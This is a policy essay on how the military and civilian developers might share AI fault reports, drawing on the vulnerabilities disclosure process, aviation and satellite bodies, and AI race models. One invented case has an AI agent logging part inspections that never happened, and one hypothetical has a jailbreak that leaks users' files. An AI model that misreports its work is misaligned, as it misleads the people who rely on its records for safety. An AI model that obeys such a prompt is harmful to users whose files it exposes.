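If an army promised to tell developers about faults in their AI models, somebody would have to decide which faults it could reveal. The United States has had a formal process for deciding this about ordinary software flaws since 2010. It has also set up bodies to help soldiers and civilians share airspace, space research and weather satellites. Some of these bodies could give orders and others could only advise, so comparing their records gives a rough idea of how much the power to give orders matters.

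### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Intelligence agencies look for software flaws they can use to break into foreign computers. When an agency finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can use the flaw for spying or tell the maker, who can then fix it. Keeping the flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed, including the American military. The U.S. government decides whether to tell the maker through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose review board includes the NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security.

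Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how U.S. agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Suppose an NSA analyst discovers a flaw in a popular router. The agency sends a description to the process's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends keeping the flaw secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to explain how each choice would affect them. Homeland Security might reply that hospitals use the router, and the CIA that it wants to use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's email. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes.

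If the board votes to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to tell the manufacturer, so a warning could arrive about three weeks after the discovery. If it votes for secrecy, it reviews the flaw every year. If an agency learns that criminals or foreign spies are using the flaw too, the members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. They can also compromise, for example by warning only certain organisations or by limiting how the NSA uses the flaw.

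The board does not vote on some flaws. If the NSA had bought the router flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or received it from a foreign government under a similar promise, it would only have to report it to the board's chair. This exception is worrying because sellers insist on such agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the board has no say over some of the flaws that other hackers are most likely to have.

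In 2017, the White House revised the process's charter to put the National Security Council in charge and make disclosure the default, unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But only the duty to report to Congress is law. The rest is policy, so a president can change the default as long as the intelligence committees hear about it. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

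Agencies have also ignored the process. Its original charter dates from 2010, but Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that until 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and it did so internally. The government revived the process in 2014.

### Thirty-nine disclosures

Figures on the board's decisions are public for only one year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. The board reviewed 29 of them for the first time that year and had kept the other ten secret in earlier years.

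The page doesn't give the number of flaws the board withheld. Officials have long said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new cases, the board withheld only about three. But it also released ten older flaws that year, so it may have been clearing a backlog, or it may have withheld more in earlier years than the 90% figure suggests. Nobody outside the government can tell which, and the 90% figure leaves out the exempt flaws.

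The government also doesn't know how many of the 39 flaws were fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information, even though Congress specifically asked for it. This is a serious gap, since flaws are disclosed to get them fixed. By early 2025 the intelligence office had published figures only for 2023, although the law required them back to 2018.

Better figures wouldn't show whether the board judges well. Katie Moussouris, who once worked on security strategy at Microsoft, pointed out that even Microsoft has trouble estimating the danger of a flaw in its own code. It may know its direct customers, but other companies build the same code into medical devices and bank machines. An AI developer has a similar problem when thousands of businesses build products on its model.

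### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", but some officials were worried enough to discuss telling Microsoft about the flaw. Another former employee said the whole Pentagon would have been vulnerable if a target had discovered the tool and turned it against the United States. At first, NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

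In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. After the NSA learned that someone had taken one of its tools, EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12, criminals used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. It disrupted British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and tax offices in Brazil.

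Many of the victims hadn't installed the available patch. Microsoft admitted in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that updating is hard for many customers, though it mainly blamed governments for hoarding flaws. An earlier warning would have given hospitals years to update instead of two months. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the NSA had done its part by telling Microsoft, but that a senior official should have told the public how serious the flaw was.

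It is hard to say whether the formal process failed here, because the board may never have considered the flaw. *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, published on Schneier on Security, argues that the NSA probably found it after the process began in 2010. That would put the discovery in the period when the NSA reviewed its own flaws. The board could have taken it up after 2014, but the government hasn't said whether it did.

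Richard Ledgett, the NSA's former deputy director, reasonably argued that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament", and outsiders can't weigh the hospitals' losses against intelligence they have never seen. But the NSA also needed to consider the risk of losing the tool, and it had already lost many secret documents to Edward Snowden in 2013.

The NSA could face the same choice with an AI model. Suppose it finds a prompt that makes a popular AI assistant reveal its users' files, and a foreign ministry uses that assistant. The agency would have a reason to keep the prompt secret, even if American companies and army units used the assistant too. A jailbreak may not count as a software flaw under the process, and if it doesn't, the NSA could withhold it from the Gold Eagle clearinghouse without a vote.

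### The aviation agency of 1958

In aviation, Congress went further and put military and civilian flights under one civilian agency. The FAA (2022) counted 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board.

In a May 1957 report, Edward Curtis, an adviser to President Eisenhower, suggested creating an independent aviation agency by 1959, according to *Air Law*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. Congress created a temporary board instead, and some members wanted to give it time to work. On April 21, 1958, a fighter jet hit an airliner near Las Vegas, killing 49 people, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Fatal Las Vegas crash in 1958 led to modern air safety system* (2018). A month later a military jet and an airliner collided over Brunswick, Maryland. *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*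 explains that the second crash changed the minds of many who had wanted to wait. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on August 23.

The law made the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first called, responsible for the safe and efficient use of airspace by both civil and military aircraft. Its first head was Elwood Quesada, a retired Air Force general who had helped design the agency. He had to mediate between supporters of military and civilian control of the airspace. His background probably made it easier for the armed forces to accept a civilian agency. The law also let commanders depart from the traffic rules in a military emergency if they notified the agency as early as they could.

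The agency soon used its powers over both military and civil aviation. Its noise rules for Los Angeles airport set minimum altitudes and routes for military aircraft as well as airliners. Around New York, it introduced radar beacons that let controllers identify individual civil and military planes. Civilians also gained some useful military technology. The beacons came from a wartime system for telling friends from enemies, and the agency adopted an Air Force radar for tracking aircraft on the ground.

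The FAA also learned from accidents. In December 1960 two airliners collided over New York. Investigators from a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, found that one jet had flown past the limit controllers had set for it, and that its pilot hadn't reported a broken radio. The FAA quickly required pilots flying on instruments to report faulty navigation or communications equipment. It also set a speed limit near airports, though only for civil aircraft. American AI policy has no similar system yet, with an outside investigator to find the cause of an accident and an agency with the legal authority to turn that finding into a duty to report.

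The number of collisions the law prevented is hard to estimate because the government was also installing much more radar. According to WTOP, radar coverage didn't connect the 48 contiguous states until 1973. The 2025 Washington collision also showed that an agency can leave a dangerous route in place even when it has both the authority and the data.

The FAA had one large advantage over any organization that might supervise AI. Controllers can see a bomber on radar and keep an airliner away from it without knowing the bomber's mission. An official investigating why a model failed on a classified network would often need to read the secret documents it was working with.

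### Two space committees

Congress faced a similar division in space in 1958. On July 29, Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA as a civilian agency, while the Pentagon kept its military space projects. Congress worried about how the two would work together, so it added a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee, with members appointed by the president. The committee's job was to ensure a full exchange of information, according to *Birth of NASA*.

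The committee had a legal basis and a clear task, but it could only advise. It couldn't settle disagreements between NASA and the Pentagon, and its members didn't run the projects they discussed. Officials who ran the projects soon made their own arrangements. In August 1959, five people from NASA and five from the Pentagon began meeting to exchange information about scientific satellites. They quickly set up a routine for keeping a current list of each side's projects.

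In 1960 NASA and the Pentagon created the Aeronautics and Astronautics Coordinating Board, and the satellite group became one of its panels. A senior official from each side co-chaired the board. Its members ran programmes in their own agencies, so they could order what they had agreed on. For instance, if the board decided that both sides should share a NASA tracking station, the NASA member could tell the station's staff to make room for the Air Force.

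The Liaison Committee existed on paper until 1965, when a government reorganisation abolished it and gave its functions to the president, according to CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. Congress had created the committee by law, but it accomplished little. The board that replaced it in practice rested on an agreement between two agencies and was still running joint reviews in the 1990s. These results count against the view that a legal basis is what makes coordination work.

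The board's task was fairly easy, though, because neither agency wanted to pay for a rocket the other was already building, so both gained by revealing their plans. It would have been harder to get either one to admit that its own rocket was unsafe. Most of these discussions probably also left out the most secret projects, such as spy satellites.

### NPOESS

In May 1994 President Clinton ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the civilian weather agency, and the Air Force to merge their polar-orbiting weather satellite programmes completely to save money. Each had run its own satellites since the 1960s. In the combined programme, called NPOESS, NOAA had overall responsibility, the Air Force led purchasing, and NASA developed new technology. NOAA and the Pentagon shared most of the cost.

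GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010) traced how the cost and schedule changed after the main contract. The original cost estimate was $6.5 billion for 1995 to 2018.

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Planned launch of the first full satellite |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | $7.0 billion | April 2009 |
| August 2005 | $8.1 billion | December 2010 |
| June 2006 | $12.5 billion | January 2013 |
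| December 2008 | $13.95 billion | January 2013 |
| June 2009 | $14.95 billion | March 2014 |

The 2006 estimate was for a smaller programme. Costs had risen so far that a defence spending law required the Pentagon to certify that NPOESS was essential to national security and still worth buying. With its partners' agreement, the Pentagon cut the programme from six satellites to four and from 13 instruments to nine. It prioritised existing weather forecasts over climate measurements, and the agencies later put some climate sensors back.

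A committee of senior officials from the three agencies was supposed to make the important decisions. But GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2009) found that the Pentagon official with the power to approve the programme's budget and schedule had never attended a meeting. He had sent the under secretary of the Air Force instead, but had not delegated that power. When the committee agreed on a plan for cost and schedule, the absent official's office overruled it, and the agencies spent several months renegotiating. They spent another year arguing over whether the official had to "consult with" the committee or "coordinate with" it.

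The committee also lost track of its decisions. GAO identified 18 tasks that the committee had set between March 2007 and December 2008, but could confirm the completion of only seven. An independent review then concluded that the programme had little chance of success and that NOAA and the Pentagon had different priorities. In February 2010 the White House split the programme. NOAA took the satellites that cross the equator in the afternoon and the Pentagon took those that cross in the early morning.

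Poor coordination was only one cause. The main imaging sensor was difficult to build, and its maker's workmanship problems would have caused delays under any committee. Separating the military and civilian programmes didn't solve everything. NOAA's first new satellite reached orbit in 2017, but the Air Force's replacement programme ended in 2012 without launching anything.

The White House kept some cooperation in place. NOAA would still provide the ground systems for both sets of satellites, and the task force encouraged the agencies to continue the joint work that had gone well. NOAA and the Air Force could share ground equipment without agreeing on what every satellite should carry. Similarly, an army and an AI company could share failure reports without building a model together.

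### Comparing the bodies

| Body | Power to decide | Access to secrets | Members' authority | Independence from the military side | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities board | Yes, for flaws it reviews | Yes | Votes can bind agencies | Weak, since the NSA runs the secretariat | One page for 2023 |
| FAA | Yes, over shared airspace | Seldom needed | Head of the agency decides | Strong | Good, partly through outside accident investigators |
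| Liaison Committee | No | In principle | Little | Partial | Little |
| Space coordinating board | By agreement | Yes, with probable exceptions | Could commit their own agencies | Partial | Little |
| NPOESS committee | In theory | Seldom the problem | Pentagon's representative couldn't decide | Weak on purchasing | Good, through GAO |

The members' authority seems to matter a great deal. The two space bodies dealt with the same agencies a couple of years apart, and the one whose members could give orders did much better. The comparison is imperfect because NASA took over the Army's main rocket team in between, which settled one of the worst quarrels. But the NPOESS committee failed in much the same way as the Liaison Committee. Its members held senior positions, but nobody from the Pentagon on the committee had the authority to approve decisions.

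This would be a problem for AI. CAISI had no permanent head in November 2026. If it sat on a committee with the NSA, its representative might have to ask the Commerce Department before promising anything, while the NSA's director could probably make commitments for the whole agency.

A coordinating body's independence matters most when the two sides want different things. The NSA gains from keeping a software flaw secret, while a hospital needs it fixed, so a board that includes several spy agencies may favor secrecy. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public can't tell how often the hacking agencies outvote the defensive ones. Publishing the vote totals without naming the flaws would answer that complaint.

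Public reporting doesn't prevent failure by itself. By November 2005, GAO had estimated that NPOESS would cost more than $10 billion, so people could see that the programme was in trouble, but it continued for over four more years. If the vulnerabilities board were failing as badly, the public might find out only after another attack like WannaCry.

There are only a few cases, all of them American, so they can't establish which feature causes success. The bodies also had different jobs. NPOESS was a purchasing project, so its overruns are weak evidence of whether the agencies warned each other of dangers. Successes are also harder to find in the record, because a body that quietly passes on good warnings leaves few documents, while a satellite programme that runs $8 billion over budget attracts auditors.

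AI also develops much faster than these bodies acted. Aviation reform took more than two years after the Grand Canyon collision, and the argument over two verbs in the NPOESS agreement lasted longer than many AI models remain the best available. If a committee needed a year to settle its own powers, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

The vulnerabilities board is already facing this problem. Public disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). An AI agent found one flaw that hackers exploited within four days of its publication. Google saw hackers use only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, so most are much less dangerous. But if the NSA also uses AI to search for flaws, the board could have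 many more cases to vote on.

AI could also make it less useful to keep flaws secret. A 2017 RAND study found that one set of secret flaws had generally lasted seven years or more before the software's maker learned of them or removed them by accident. If a rival's AI model can now find the same flaw in months, the NSA gains less intelligence by keeping it secret, and an annual review may come too late. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the government has to change the process because of the many flaws that AI is expected to find. One modest change would be to review a withheld flaw whenever a company releases a model that is much better at hacking, since others are most likely to find the flaw then.

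## Can sharing information make an AI race more dangerous?

Sharing information about AI can help a rival developer catch up, and two developers who are nearly level may both take less care over safety in order to finish first. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem with simple mathematical models. In most of these models, spreading capabilities makes a close race more dangerous, while making it easier to build safe AI reduces the danger. Some of the most useful information both spreads capabilities and makes safe AI easier to build.

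### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

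A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − d to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will overtake if

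s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is more than 1, because more caution would let the follower overtake and less would add risk without any benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also derive it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

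With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 0.6. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That win would be worth just under 0.3 to the follower, more than the 0.25 it gets if the leader wins. When the leader chooses 0.4, both outcomes are worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake.

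Now suppose the leader shares know-how that halves the gap to 0.1. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the probability of disaster rises to 0.8, even though neither team has become more hostile.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technologies or merging into joint projects. In the example, halving enmity to 0.25 would cut the probability of disaster from 0.6 to 0.2. But if sharing technology also halved the gap, the probability would stay at 0.6. These figures are useful mainly for showing which changes make a race more or less dangerous. They are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a company's enmity on a scale from 0 to 1.

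### When safety becomes cheaper

In the original model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. A better safety method could reduce that loss, so the next calculation multiplies safety by a factor, k, making a team's score c − k·s. This is a new extension of the model, not a published result. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the follower now has to choose a safety level below s − d/k. The same comparison as before gives s = d/(k·e) for the leader, again with a maximum of 1.

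| What the teams share | Gap | Cost of safety, k | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Capabilities | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A safety method | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Something that does both | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Sharing capabilities therefore makes the race more dangerous, while sharing safety methods makes it safer. Information that improves both makes the race safer only if it reduces what developers sacrifice for safety by a larger proportion than it narrows the gap between them.

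Information that helps with safety and also improves performance is common in AI. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they prefer, which can make it both safer and better at its job. Methods of testing for dangerous abilities cause a similar problem. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, for example by telling it to think step by step, and a rival can use the same technique to improve its product.

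The table covers the case where neither team had the safety method beforehand. If only the leader has it, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. The follower would have to accept a safety level below 0.3 to win, and would rather have the payoff of 0.5 it gets if the leader succeeds safely. Giving the follower the method would then raise the probability of disaster from 0 to 0.2. If only the follower has the method, the probability of disaster is about 0.73, and sharing the method with the leader would cut it to 0.2.

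This result counts against companies sharing every safety method. But it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which seems wrong for military and civilian AI. An army could be using the second-best model while hospitals use the best one, and either could fail badly. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster too, the race became more dangerous, partly because each side got less of the benefit of its own caution. The case for giving the follower a cheap safety method is stronger in that situation.

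The calculation also assumes that the leader uses the whole benefit of a lower k to increase safety, giving up 0.4 of its score both before and after k falls. A real company might instead give up less of its score and move faster. If it gave up only 0.2, its safety level would fall back to 0.4, and the method would not have improved safety.

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, lets users explore whether a cheap safety method that everyone knows about would always make AI safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concluded that technical safety research might not be enough by itself. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied how the price of computing power affects companies' spending on safety, and called the cost of safety the "safety tax".

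Still, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes a reasonable case for rival companies to coordinate their safety research. Each company has a commercial reason to release models before its safeguards are ready, and that reason is weaker if good safeguards cost less.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Telling a rival how capable your AI system is differs from telling it how to build one. Armstrong and colleagues examined the effect of knowing a rival's capability, using a mathematical model in which each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

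If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, two competing teams both choose s = µ/(2e). If each knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e). If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = d/e as before. All three have a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two sets of values:

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Both are public |
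|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know if cutting corners will help. When each team knows only its own strength, weak teams become reckless, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When teams also know each other's strength, even a strong team can become reckless if its rival is close behind. Which of these two cases is worse depends on the values.

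More competitors also make a public race more dangerous, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. With five teams instead of two, the probability in the bottom right corner rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

In all of these calculations, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model, the team with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 62% of the time at m = 5 and about 99% of the time at m = 50.

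When luck matters more, teams gain less by cutting corners, so they are generally more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous than private information only when leads were decisive enough. In their main example, the threshold was m = 6, where m measures how decisive a lead is. At that level, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below it, public information was safer because a team that learned it was far behind could stop taking risks.

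They illustrated this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40, and it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Credible information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that the Soviets were further along than they had thought, and President Eisenhower sped up his own satellite programme.

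These cases fit the model well, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. Their fission example is less convincing. They attribute physicists' growing secrecy around 1940 to increasing confidence that a bomb was possible, but the fall of France also helped persuade physicists to accept Gregory Breit's committee. In the model's terms, the fall of France was largely a rise in enmity.

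### When rivals can respond

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what it later learns. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate, g, and the danger begins when the most capable model gets ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed, set at 1, or keep pace with safety knowledge.

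The firms' choices depend on the effective hazard, which is roughly how quickly a disaster tends to arrive if both keep racing. In one example, where g is 0.5, the firms cannot pace permanently if the effective hazard is below 0.5. If it is above 1, a firm would sometimes slow down even if its rival kept racing. If it is between 0.5 and 1, the firms could settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

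Secrecy matters most in this middle range. Suppose each firm learns about the other's new models only six months after they are built. A firm could race secretly during that time and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. If the delay is too long, cheating is too tempting and neither firm will pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR.

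This gives a better reason for openness than the one-shot model does, because a firm can make its own restraint depend on its rival's. The evaluator would have to report how capable the new models were, but not how the firm built them.

Faster reporting isn't always enough, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines two firms that stop development permanently instead of adjusting their speed. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may continue until disaster. But if the firms only partly trust each other, somewhat faster news can make each want to wait for the other to stop first. Speeding up the news could therefore undermine an early stop, and only speeding it up further would restore it.

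### How well the assumptions fit

People may not respond to a gap as the basic model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a simple race game. According to the rules in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a player one step, and the player pays a cost. An unsafe move advances the player one and a half steps but increases the risk of a later setback. The game ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the player in front wins the prize.

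In the experimental game, falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies and armies behave the same way, helping one that has fallen behind might sometimes make it more careful. The evidence for this is limited because a setback in the game hurts only the winner, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Other models also give conflicting results on whether a larger gap between leader and follower is more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a moderately hostile or weak follower would avoid a risky technology unless it caught up with the leader. Helping it catch up would then be dangerous, as in the basic model. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that work, a larger gap was more dangerous when enmity was high, perhaps because a desperate rival has little to lose by gambling.

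Teams in these models also know how safe their AI is, but real developers often don't. OpenAI, for instance, never decided to accept the Hugging Face break-in in order to stay ahead. A report of a similar failure elsewhere might have helped it choose better precautions, much like lowering k.

Another doubtful assumption is that the winner takes everything. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell models, and the company in second place still has customers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries instead of companies and lets the winner's advantage vary from nothing to everything. A smaller advantage should have much the same effect as lower enmity, since a country loses less by coming second. The winner-takes-all assumption may be more realistic for a military race in which one country expects to dominate the other.

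*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons a company might develop AI too quickly: competition with rivals, impatience for future profits, and the fact that others bear some of the harm from the risks it takes. The last two could make even a company with no close rival too hasty, so keeping capabilities secret wouldn't remove them.

The race models fit the relationship between an American company and the Pentagon least well. The two disagree about money and permitted uses, but they aren't usually trying to build the same model first. If their enmity is only 0.1, the leader in the basic model can take every safety precaution with a lead of just 0.1. An Army unit that tells Google about a fault in Gemini is therefore unlikely to start a race.

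The more serious risk is that the information will spread beyond its original recipient. If the Pentagon passed a Google method on to OpenAI, that could narrow the gap between the two companies. A leak could also help a Chinese developer. This is an argument for restricting who sees the information and what they may do with it, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do, rather than for keeping military and civilian developers apart.

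A government could also enter the race as a developer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, but that a cautious public developer can help in some circumstances. The Department of Energy, which works on AI for national security, could be that developer if the government were willing to let others finish first, which seems unlikely in a military competition.

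### Deciding what to share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a practical way to sort information that the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs) might give their foreign partners. The criteria are whether the information includes sensitive or proprietary research, and whether a leak could improve AI capabilities or threaten national security. The last column here adds the likely effect in the race model.

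| Thurnherr's group | Examples | When to share | Likely effect on a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Definitions of incidents, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software | By default | Makes safety cheaper and barely changes the gap |
| "Gray Area" | Early safety research, capability forecasts, detailed testing methods, test results after release | Case by case | May make safety cheaper but also narrow the gap |
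| "High Trust" | Test results and model access before release, cyberattacks on AI companies, model weights | With trusted partners, if at all | Could narrow the gap considerably or reveal how small it is |

"High Trust" doesn't mean that nobody should share the information. CAISI could hardly test unreleased models for military dangers without letting Pentagon specialists see the models. Thurnherr's advice is about a network of several countries, where a leak is more likely. A leak there could make the institutes lose the trust of companies that voluntarily let them test new models.

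The scheme has no category for an army's report that a model failed. Thurnherr acknowledges that the groups are broad and that people will need to divide them further. The type of error might belong in the grey area even if the details of the operation stayed classified. An unclassified test that reproduced the error could go to every developer whose model might make the same error, unless the test also showed attackers how to cause it.

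Bucknall and colleagues asked which safety topics geopolitical rivals, such as the United States and China, could work on together. They considered whether the work might advance AI generally, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or let someone cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judged two areas relatively easy. The first was research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system. For example, a country might confirm how much computing power it had used to train a model without revealing the training method. Even this has risks, because inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security. The second was shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which mostly record what both sides already know.

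They thought cooperation on infrastructure and model evaluations would be harder, though still worth considering. Much of their concern about infrastructure was that a rival could use shared computers to build dangerous systems. They thought high-level testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, probably wouldn't expose sensitive details of national infrastructure. They may therefore disagree less than it seems with Thurnherr, who would share testing software by default.

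Bucknall and colleagues didn't compare the benefits of cooperating in each area, so the easiest areas for cooperation may not be the most useful. For example, even if the Pentagon and Google agreed on what counts as an incident, Google couldn't fix Gemini until someone reported an incident to it.

Rivals have occasionally shared technology that makes weapons safer without making them more powerful. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early versions were simple enough to describe without giving away secrets about the weapons.

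Leaders can also ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of leading are high, this bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a rough precedent, since most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI version would be harder to arrange, because a model shared for civilian use can often do military work too.

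## What would a mandatory clearing body for AI do, and would it work?

Some developers withhold safety information to avoid starting a race, and others to protect a contract. A law could require them to share it. For about 15 months from October 2023, the United States required companies to report some of their AI work to the government. Members of Congress have since proposed broader reporting requirements, and some want the government to review every frontier model before release.

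An invented case helps to compare the proposals. An Army test team is trying out an agent that keeps helicopter maintenance records. In 3 of 200 trials, the agent records that a mechanic has inspected a part when nobody has. The agent runs on a commercial model that hospitals also use to track safety checks on patients. The team used classified data about which helicopters can fly, so its report is classified too. Neither the model's developer nor any hospital has noticed the fault.

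### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and what their red-teaming had found. The order defined these as models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. In practice, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

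Computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous an AI model is. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments use it because they can measure it before training starts, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The threshold also spares small firms. But Belfield accepts that the threshold would be much less attractive if better methods let developers build powerful models with less computing power.

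Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The act was an awkward basis for a permanent duty because Congress wrote it to secure industrial supplies and renews it for only a few years at a time. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

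The order would not have helped with the helicopter records. It required companies to report their own tests, and the Army's testers had no duty to tell anyone.

Two proposals from June 2026 would put reporting duties into law, so a new president couldn't cancel them alone. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour to the Commerce Department, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, and could share reports with intelligence agencies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require outside audits twice a year and reports of critical incidents, with fines of up to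 $1 million a day, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Under Moran's bill, the seven-day period begins when the developer discovers the problem, so it may never start if the Army doesn't tell the developer about a problem with its agent.

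### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

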